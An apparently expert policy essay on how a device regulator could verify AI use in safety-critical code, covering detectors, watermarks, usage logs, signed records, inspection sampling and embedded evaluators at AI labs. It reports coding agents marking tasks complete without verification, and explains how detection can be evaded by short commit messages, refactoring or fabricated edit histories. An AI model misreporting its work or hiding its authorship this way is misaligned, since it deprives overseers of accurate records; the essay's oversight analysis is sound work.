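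A code detector estimates whether an AI model wrote a piece of code. Its developers usually train it on human-written and AI-written samples, and it learns which features differ, such as variable names, comments and layout. The firm needs to provide only a copy of the code, which an FDA reviewer would have to request.

For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples from people and 77 models. They trained detectors on programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on a mix that also included other languages and kinds of software. On a measure that gives equal weight to human and AI code, the best detector scored 43 out of 100, below the 46 for random guessing. The detectors averaged 63 on familiar languages and kinds of code, but only 20 when the language was familiar and the kind of software was new. Few developers are likely to have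 trained detectors on infusion-pump firmware. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did better without being trained for the task, but scored only 62.

Code that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. The best detector in the same study labelled 58% of such code as entirely AI-written and put 23% of purely human code in the wrong category. If an agent drafted the dose check and the engineer rewrote half of it, a detector would help little in deciding whether the AI use was "substantial". *Droid* (2025) likewise found that most detectors struggled with code that a model had only refined, and were almost useless on code from models trained to imitate human code.

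Detectors do not do much better on real projects. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, examined 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source projects. They removed every line that named an AI tool and tested whether detectors could pick out the commits made by agents, which were 5.9% of the test set. The best detector found about half of them, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents.

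Most of the signal came from commit messages rather than code. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long and people's were ten. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project, their main detector recognised Claude Code barely better than chance. An engineer who wanted to hide an agent's work could ask it for short messages.

Detectors can also miss agents that were not in their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector found only 0.5% of its commits. Of the commits it flagged, 6.9% were Claude Code's, barely above the 6.0% expected from random flagging.

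Some published results look much stronger. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% for telling five agents apart across 33,580 proposed changes. But agents had submitted all of those changes, so the classifier only had to decide which agent submitted each one. *AgenTag* (2026) found that agents can be identified by how they write their descriptions, but a person can easily rewrite those.

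### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be misleading when AI use is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written modules and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. An assessor runs it on 1,000 modules from each of two firms. Engineers used AI for 300 of the modules at one firm and 20 at the other.

| | 300 AI-written modules | 20 AI-written modules |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written modules flagged | 270 | 18 |
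| Human-written modules flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88.5% | 27% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its flags are less reliable at the second firm because that firm has far more human-written modules that could be flagged by mistake.

This is a serious problem for anyone who enforces a ban, because the better people obey it, the larger the share of accusations that are wrong. At the second firm, an overseer who punished every flag would punish honest work on 49 modules to catch 18 breaches. The flags could still help an assessor decide what to examine, since reading the 67 flagged modules instead of all 1,000 would find 18 of the 20 that AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues similarly think their own detectors can set priorities for review but can't establish who wrote a commit.

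### Detectors for text

A pump submission also contains a lot of prose, including requirements, the risk file and test plans. Detectors for prose can raise far fewer false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 5,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

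At that rate, a flag is strong evidence even when AI use is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents are AI-written and the detector catches half of them. It would flag those ten and, on average, 0.2 human-written documents, so about 98% of its flags would be right. At 0.11%, the highest false-alarm rate consistent with Nakajima and Mizuno's data, about 90% would still be right. However, their abstracts all came from one journal, and nobody seems to have run the same test on safety requirements, which are repetitive and formulaic.

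A negative result from the detector is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite human abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, a newer model. One type of detector that the researchers trained themselves caught more than 99% of rewrites by one model version but only 3.8% of those by the vendor's next version. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but falsely flagged about one human abstract in eight.

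Results also depend on how an overseer treats partial AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed on 118. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors produced few false positives when only essays labelled entirely AI-written were counted, but many more when "mixed" labels were included. A rule that allows AI to polish a document but not to write it depends on telling partial AI use from full AI authorship. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this problem in peer review.

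### Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the AI system puts into its output. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible next words or symbols into two groups at every step, and the model picks more often from one of them. Someone with the key can count how often the code uses that group. Code from any other source should use it about half the time.

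If the model had 200 free choices and picked from the favoured group 140 times, the odds of that happening by chance would be below one in ten million. Code leaves fewer free choices than prose because a misplaced symbol stops a program from working. A short dose check might have only 30. If the model picked from the favoured group 21 times, the same 70% share, the odds would be about one in 47, which is too weak as evidence to support an accusation.

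Rewriting the code weakens or removes the mark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested marks that a separate program adds after a model has written the code. The researchers asked other models to refactor the marked code, or restructure it without changing what it does. Strong models removed the marks by choosing new names and structures throughout. The marks survived in 32.8% of the files that GPT-3.5 rewrote, but only because that older model left parts of the code unchanged.

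Marks that the model builds in as it writes can be sturdier. *SWaRL* (2026) reports that its marks remained fairly detectable on one set of test problems after two small models had rewritten the code, scoring 0.82 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *SynMark* (2026) ties its mark to what the code means instead of to the names in it, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect of rewriting. *RoCoMark* (November 2026) still described resistance to AI rewriting as a pressing research challenge.

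Watermarks also depend on the model's vendor. The FDA would need a key or a checking service from every vendor whose model a pump maker might use, and a firm could avoid watermarks entirely by running an open model that doesn't add them. A surviving watermark would be good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a missing one would be consistent with a human author, an unmarked model or a rewrite.

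### Usage logs

A usage log records requests to an AI system, ideally with the user, time, prompt and reply. A firm can keep one by sending all requests through its own server, or it can ask the AI provider for the records. The provider's copy is more useful to an overseer because the firm doesn't control it, just as Volkswagen didn't control the instruments that researchers used to test its cars on the road.

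A log's contents depend heavily on its settings. The ordinary audit log for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, covers agent activity on the GitHub website but not prompts sent from an engineer's own computer. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), large customers can now collect prompts, replies and the agent's actions from common code editors, but only if they switch the feature on. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* lists fields that identify each session and the person who started it. A pump maker that never enabled these records would have little to show an inspector, and the provider might not have kept a copy either. A GitHub guide describes how Copilot discards data while handling a request.

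Logs can link AI use to particular code. *RECAP* (2026) describes a research tool that compares Copilot's replies with the changes a programmer records within the next five minutes, and also marks edits that may have come from an outside source. *Tracybot* (2026) maps each line of code to the prompt that produced it. If a person edits a line only slightly, such as by renaming a variable, it remains attributed to the agent.

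A detailed log can also help test claims that code was checked. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions with coding agents, containing 20,577 tool actions. They estimate that 57.8% of the tasks that an agent marked complete after editing code had no proof of completion between the edit and the mark. About 23% of episodes with code edits ended without independent verification after the last edit. An assessor with such a log could see whether anyone ran the dose-check tests after the agent's final change, which matters more to a patient than whether the firm declared its use of AI.

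### Comparing logs with declarations

An inspector can check a sample of modules instead of reading every log. Suppose the pump maker declares which of its 200 modules AI helped to write, but wrongly lists ten as free of AI. The inspector draws 20 modules at random, searches the logs for AI sessions that touched each one, and compares the results with the declaration.

If a firm hides AI use in ten of 200 modules and an inspector checks 20 at random, the chance of missing all ten is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or about 34%. The inspector therefore has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false declaration. Checking 40 modules raises this to about 90%. If the firm hid AI use in only two modules, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 19% of the time.

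The size of the firm makes little difference to the chance of catching a false declaration. If 100 of a firm's 2,000 modules were falsely declared, a sample of 20 would still include at least one of them about 64% of the time. This makes sampling practical for a regulator with few staff, as long as the inspector picks the modules after the firm has filed its declarations. A false declaration found this way is also much stronger evidence than a detector's flag, because the inspector can show the firm the session in which the model wrote the code.

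The calculation assumes that every hidden use left a log. If engineers used personal accounts for seven of the ten modules, only three would be discoverable, and the chance of catching one would fall from 66% to 27%. An inspector should therefore check how complete the logs are before relying on the comparison, for example by asking an engineer to use each approved tool on the spot and confirming that the session appears in the log.

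### Labels on commits

The labels that coding agents add to commits take no extra effort and are stored in the code's history, but people can remove them. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text and Cursor lets them turn its label off. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that an accurate label can also disappear when a project combines several commits into one.

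Labels can also mark human work as AI-assisted, so a regulator that counts them can overcount AI use. In March 2026, a change to Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to the commits of people who hadn't used Copilot, including some who had turned its chat features off, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. The telecoms standards body 3GPP had to correct the commit history of its speech-coding software, as its *Resolve "Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code"* records.

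An accurate label may still reveal little about how much the AI did. According to *Developers and Generative AI* (2026), a short note crediting Copilot might mean that it completed a few lines or that it wrote the whole change from a prompt. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) looked at 14,300 commits and found that developers often mentioned AI tools but rarely stated that the AI had written part of the code. For the dose check, an inspector could treat a label as a reason to ask for the session log, but not as a substitute for it.

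### Signed build records

Software firms already use signed records to protect against tampering. When a build server turns source code into a finished program, it can record the source version, the settings and the outside components, then sign the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can tell whether somebody has altered it since. SLSA is a specification for such records, and in-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step in producing software.

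These records would help FDA confirm that the program in a pump came from the code that an assessor examined, but they don't normally cover how anyone wrote that code. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) explains that the records identify who carried out each build or release step, and on what inputs, but do not follow the detailed process of AI-assisted writing. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating these records as automatic proof that the software meets its requirements, that a person authorised it or that it is safe.

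Two employees of JFrog, a company that sells software for managing and securing releases, have proposed extending the idea to agents (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). In their scheme, the firm's systems save a log of each agent session. When someone commits the resulting code, the system signs a statement that identifies the commit, the model, the responsible person and a digital fingerprint of each log. Editing a log later would change its fingerprint and expose the edit. A release system could then refuse any commit without a valid statement.

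Kainan and Hershman describe the design and acknowledge its limits, but they don't report on it in use. A signature shows which signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it. It doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and it can't stop somebody from deleting the whole record. If an engineer used a chatbot on a phone, the signed statement would still be valid but wouldn't mention the chatbot.

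### Records made during the work and records written afterwards

Some of this evidence comes into existence because the work happened, while other evidence exists only because someone later described the work.

| Record | When it arises | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider's usage log | During the work | Get the provider to alter it, or avoid it by using another account |
| Session log on the engineer's computer | During the work | Edit or delete it before the firm copies or signs it |
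| Signed build record | During the build | Steal the signing key or feed the build false inputs |
| Commit label | When someone saves the change | Edit one line |
| Engineer's declaration | Afterwards, from memory | Write a false sentence |

A false declaration takes one sentence, and its author knows what the overseer wants to hear. Records made during the work are harder to falsify because there are more of them and they have to agree. Suppose an agent produced the dose check in four minutes and the engineer wants it to look handwritten. The engineer would have to make the provider's log, the session log, the code's edit history and the times of the test runs all fit the false account, although different systems hold them. The engineer would also have to start before knowing which module an inspector might choose.

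A determined cheat can still fake early records. An AI agent could generate a believable history of small edits and false starts, and *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* acknowledges that someone can fabricate material before the system records it. The firm can reduce this risk by copying each record, as it is created, to a system that the engineer can't change. It also has to keep the records long enough. A pump may be in use for many years, and an inspector investigating a death couldn't use logs that the firm had deleted after a month.

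### Why non-use is harder to prove

A single AI session whose output matches the dose check is enough to prove that AI helped write it. Non-use is harder to prove, because the firm would have to check every device, account and person that could have contributed. The evidence for non-use is therefore usually that a search found no sign of AI use, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

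Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a change proposed to an open-source media player. The change touched 95 files, added 8,770 lines and carried no AI label. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. The public record does not settle who was right. A commit history without AI labels is weak evidence that AI was not used. In *Between the Commits* (2026), 117 of 205 projects with recorded AI sessions had no commits credited to AI, though some of those sessions may not have produced code that people kept.

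Three ordinary habits can defeat a search of the firm's records:

- **Personal accounts.** An engineer may use a private subscription on a work computer or a phone. VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* explains that saved AI sessions belong to the user's personal account and that administrators can't see them by default.
- **Retyped output.** If an engineer types in a chatbot's answer by hand, the firm's edit history shows only a person typing. A watermark could survive an exact copy, because the pattern lies in the choice of words and symbols, but not if the engineer also changed the names and structure.
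- **AI inside ordinary tools.** An early version of the Linux kernel's rule, which *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance* reproduces, told contributors not to list basic tools such as editors. Editors now include AI features, so an engineer could honestly report no AI use after accepting dozens of suggested lines. A form should ask whether any tool suggested code, tests or wording, whatever the tool is called.

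This difference favours disclosure mandates over bans. A firm that admits using AI can attach the session logs for the overseer to check. Under a ban, a firm that complied has nothing comparable to attach, and the overseer can punish only the breaches that leave strong evidence. ICML's hidden phrases were evidence of this kind, but their absence from a review did not prove that the reviewer had avoided AI. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to one track in 2026 after screening the whole track with Pangram. The rejections may well have been accurate, but Pangram can miss many rewrites, so the papers that passed may still have contained AI text.

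A ban is easier to check if it covers a place instead of a person's conduct. The pump maker could have one engineer write the dose-check tests in a room without phones, on a computer with no internet connection and no AI software. An inspector could examine the computer, the network and the entry records. This would show that nobody could have pasted in a model's output, but not that the engineer had never discussed the tests with a chatbot at home. These precautions would be practical for one engineer over a week, but much less so for a team of 50 over two years.

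## Inspection studies: what overseers do with the information

An accurate record of AI use helps an overseer only if some possible entry would change the inspection. For example, an FDA inspector who has a week at the pump maker and can open any of its 200 software modules might use the record to open a different module, ask a different question or request a different test.

### When a fact is worth collecting

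Decision theorists value information by comparing the best choice someone could make with it to the best choice they could make without it. If the best choice is the same whatever the information turns out to be, the information has no value for that decision, even if it is true.

Suppose 10 of the pump's 200 modules contain a serious fault, and the inspector has time to examine 20 modules well enough to find any fault. An inspector who picks 20 at random will find one faulty module on average. Suppose the firm then discloses that AI helped with 180 modules, and all ten faulty modules happen to be among them. Picking 20 of those at random raises the average only to 1.1. But if the firm discloses that one agent wrote both the code and the tests for 40 modules, and eight of the faulty modules are among those, an inspector who picks 20 of the 40 will find four on average. These figures are invented,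 but whatever the real numbers are, a label that covers nearly every module can't narrow the search much.

### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The best evidence on how information can direct inspections comes from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used injury reports to choose some of the workplaces it inspected. Each year until 2011, it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, requiring them to report the previous year's injuries from logs it made them keep. The roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random.

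*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery to compare workplaces that OSHA's software had picked for inspection with others on the same lists from 2001 to 2010. It estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, meaning those that keep someone off work, over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

Johnson and colleagues then asked whether OSHA could have chosen better workplaces to inspect. Using half of the lottery sample, they trained one model to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent there. The models used past injuries, industry, size, location, earlier inspections and a credit score. The researchers tested them on the other half of the sample and repeated the exercise with 250 random splits. OSHA could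 have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries, a simpler method, did nearly as well. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, the researchers put the gain at up to 16,000 injuries prevented and almost $1 billion over the decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

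Much of this gain came from data that OSHA already held. The agency had been ranking workplaces by one recent year's injury rate, whereas the models combined several years of injuries with other facts. An overseer of AI use might likewise gain more from analysing the submissions it already has than from adding a question to the form.

The estimated benefit of an inspection is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, in which each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, a 4% fall that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably too low, because it covers a shorter period and does not adjust for the 24% of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected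 within the next three years. Inspections still look worthwhile. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, before subtracting what employers spent on improvements.

The study also relied on employers to count their own injuries. OSHA, which could impose large fines for errors, audited a random sample of survey responses against the injury logs and found little misreporting. An employer who knew that a model was using its answers to choose inspection targets might still report less carefully. The lottery covered only workplaces with high injury rates, so the results may not apply to those with low rates.

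A device regulator couldn't copy OSHA's method yet, because it has nothing comparable to injury counts for AI-drafted code. Nobody has shown that AI use predicts faults in pump software, or which kind of use does. FDA could start to find out by having inspectors examine a few randomly chosen modules on every visit, in addition to those they pick themselves, and record any faults with the firm's answers about AI. Progress would be slow, because if 5% of modules had a serious fault, 300 random checks would find only about 15, enough to reveal a large difference between kinds of AI use but not a small one.

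### When reports outnumber readers

OSHA's survey produced one comparable number per workplace, which software could rank. Free-text reports are harder to process in bulk, and the threat of a penalty can increase their number. Banks, for example, must tell the authorities about transactions that might involve money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Előd Takáts modelled banks that face a fine for failing to report a case that later proves criminal. In the model, when the fine is very high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, and investigators struggle to tell which reports matter. Takáts found that the empirical evidence was consistent with the model, and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

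This complicates the earlier model of hiding and disclosing AI use, in which a higher penalty F always makes a firm more willing to disclose. A pump maker that feared a ruinous fine for one missing label could label all 200 modules as AI-assisted, including those where a tool had only corrected the spelling in a comment. Nobody could accuse it of hiding anything, but FDA would learn almost nothing. One remedy is to require extra work for each label, such as independent tests of every module the firm lists as AI-drafted. Like Takáts's fee, this would discourage careless over-reporting. It would also burden firms that disclose honestly, so FDA would have to limit the requirement to modules where a fault could injure someone.

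### Software ingredient lists and signed attestations

The closest precedent for an AI-use record is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program and their versions. Since 2023, US law has required makers of network-capable medical devices to submit one to FDA. The lists are useful because people can act on them. When someone discovers a security flaw in a version of an open-source library, a program can search thousands of SBOMs to identify every affected device, and the makers can then issue a fix.

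Customers seem to demand these lists more than regulators do. In Black Duck's survey of embedded-software professionals, more than 70% of organisations had to produce one, 39.4% mainly for customers or partners and 31.5% because of industry regulation. Makers also use this information often themselves, and about 39% scanned their components with every build. There seems to be no published count of how often FDA reviewers open the lists or how often a list changes a decision.

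After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, federal agencies also tried using signed statements to assess suppliers' security. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the government developed a standard form for this. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies not to use a software product until they had an attestation from its producer that it followed secure development practices.

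OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and rejects a single method for every agency. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB also complained that the rules had diverted agencies from requirements suited to their own software and had neglected insecure hardware. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that agencies may still ask for the form but no longer have to.

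The decision is poor evidence that attestations failed, because it came from an administration that was reversing its predecessor's policies, and "unproven" doesn't mean ineffective. But the form had a weakness that an AI-use declaration would share. A supplier that wanted to keep selling had a strong reason to sign, so an agency would have received much the same answer from careful and careless firms. By contrast, an ingredient list differs from product to product, and a customer with the right tools can compare it with the software.

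### Why a yes-or-no question wears out

Suppose FDA added one question to its form: "Did you use AI to develop this software?" Information theory measures how much an answer tells the reader, on average, in bits. If a share p of firms answers yes, the average information is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Share answering yes | Information per answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bit |
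| 89% | 0.50 bit |
| 97% | 0.19 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bit |

If half of firms would answer yes when asked whether they use AI, the reader can't guess a firm's answer in advance, so the answer provides a full bit of information. Black Duck found that 89.3% of companies in its survey already used AI coding assistants. If pump makers are similar and answer honestly, the answer provides about half a bit, and that amount will shrink every year as the remaining firms adopt AI.

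A "no" is rarer and more informative than a "yes", but less reliable. Suppose 89 of 100 firms use AI and one in ten of those users denies it. FDA then receives about 20 denials, 11 true and nine false, so an inspector who reduced scrutiny after a "no" would be wrong almost half the time.

Bits measure only how unpredictable an answer is. Knowing whether the lead engineer was born in the first half of the year would provide nearly a full bit, but it wouldn't help an inspector. A good question has answers that vary between modules and would change what the inspector does.

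### A record for the dose check

An inspector's choices are the best guide to what a disclosure should ask for. During a visit, the inspector decides which modules to open, what evidence to request, whom to interview and what to try on the pump. After a fault is found elsewhere, FDA must also decide which other products to examine. The table has a field for each of these five choices, filled in for the hypothetical dose check.

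| Field | Entry | What the inspector does as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Which part | Dose-limit check, IEC 62304 class C | Opens this module before the display code |
| Which task | An engineer wrote the requirement; an agent drafted the function and all 24 tests | Requests new tests from someone who has read the requirement but not the code |
| Who checked it, and how | One engineer read the code, saw the tests pass and wrote no tests | Asks that engineer to explain how the function handles each kind of input |
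| What nobody checked | No test for a drug without a library entry, or for a damaged library file | Programs an unlisted drug into a pump to see whether it blocks the infusion |
| Tool and version | Version 3.2 of one coding agent, for both code and tests | Nothing more that day, but can trace other modules if version 3.2 proves unreliable |

If the entries showed that a second engineer had written the tests without seeing the code, and that the tests covered unlisted drugs, the inspector might spend ten minutes on the dose check and move on to the alarm software. Because the firm wrote the entries itself, the inspector could check them against session logs.

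The fourth field is the most useful and the hardest to fill in. If the form only asked what remains unchecked, engineers would usually write "nothing", because an engineer who had thought of the unlisted drug would already have tested it. The form should instead make the firm list every hazard in its risk file that involves the function and name the test that covers each one. FDA's list of pump problems includes loading the wrong drug library, which can leave a drug without an entry. An engineer would find no test to write beside that hazard, and would probably fix the fault before any inspector saw the record.

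Other commonly proposed fields would not change what the inspector does on the visit. The form's designer can test a field by writing two opposite entries and asking what the inspector would do after reading each. If the inspector would do the same thing in both cases, the designer should remove the field.

The percentage of AI-written lines doesn't help an inspector decide what to examine, because the dose check deserves a close look whether the agent wrote 30% of it or 90%. A statement that a competent person reviewed all AI output doesn't help either, since every firm would make it. The firm's reason for using AI and the time it saved may interest managers but don't affect safety. Full prompts can help an investigator after an accident, but they are too long to read routinely, so the firm should keep them in its logs and produce them on request. FDA will need the tool's version only if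 a problem emerges later, so it belongs at the end of the record or in a searchable database.

The record should also be short enough for someone to read. If 30 of the pump's 200 modules are class C, recording five fields for each takes 150 entries. A program could list first the modules where one agent wrote both the code and the tests. Covering all 200 modules would add 850 entries, mostly about code that can't seriously hurt a patient.

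### Access instead of paper

Even a well-designed record covers only what its designers thought to ask. An overseer can instead place people inside the firm to read logs and talk to staff. In late 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in a similar way. As part of their work, the evaluators at Anthropic looked directly at AI use to learn how much it was speeding up the development of new AI models.

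A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on headcount, computing and AI usage. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

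In a report published in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An overseer with only the public report would have had less reason to ask about that threshold.

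Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that deep access for evaluators is a substitute for publishing it. The public therefore has to trust METR. This would be less of a problem for a device regulator, since the FDA already reads confidential files and can act on them without publishing them.

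OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. One of them, Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI without payment from the company, which had to approve each person and would decide on any request for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

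The rule on conversations matters most for engineering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four groups. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The FDA learned about Purolea's AI agents because people at the firm told its inspectors. Under terms like Apollo's, an inspector who heard that nobody had read the agent's tests would need the firm's confirmation or separate proof before saying so in a public letter.

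Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also objected that assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages and could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. It added that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected its relationships with assessors to deepen.

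The case for access is that some problems can't be seen in a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model just before release miss risks that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with the finished pump could discover that it accepts any dose of an unlisted drug, but not that one agent had written the code and tests for 40 other modules.

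Access takes a lot of staff time, however. METR's stay at Anthropic used about 27 person-weeks to study one main question. If a visit to a pump maker took one inspector a week, the same effort would cover about 27 firms. The FDA could not station people at every device maker, so it would still need written records to decide where to send them. A week of unrestricted access to a few firms, some chosen from their records and some at random, would also discourage the others from filing careless entries.

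### A proposal for AI companies to disclose their own AI use

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (Defense One, 26 October 2026), the framework would give the federal government a closer view of that use. The proposal is a disclosure mandate for engineers whose product is itself an AI system.

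A statement that a developer uses AI would be almost useless here, because all the leading developers do. METR's study suggests more useful questions, such as how much faster the work is going, which tasks AI has taken over and how much of the result people still check. Government officials would also need to base some decision on the answers. For example, they might set a rate of progress in advance and send independent evaluators to any company that reported exceeding it.

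Anthropic's August report shows why overseers might also need to see the evidence. A company whose private estimate is just under the threshold can truthfully report that it has not reached the threshold, even if it thinks the true figure may be higher. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders to make independent audits of AI models mandatory, arguing that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. Auditors with a legal right to the underlying data could check whether a company's estimate was reasonable and ask about its uncertainty, which a single reported number doesn't show.
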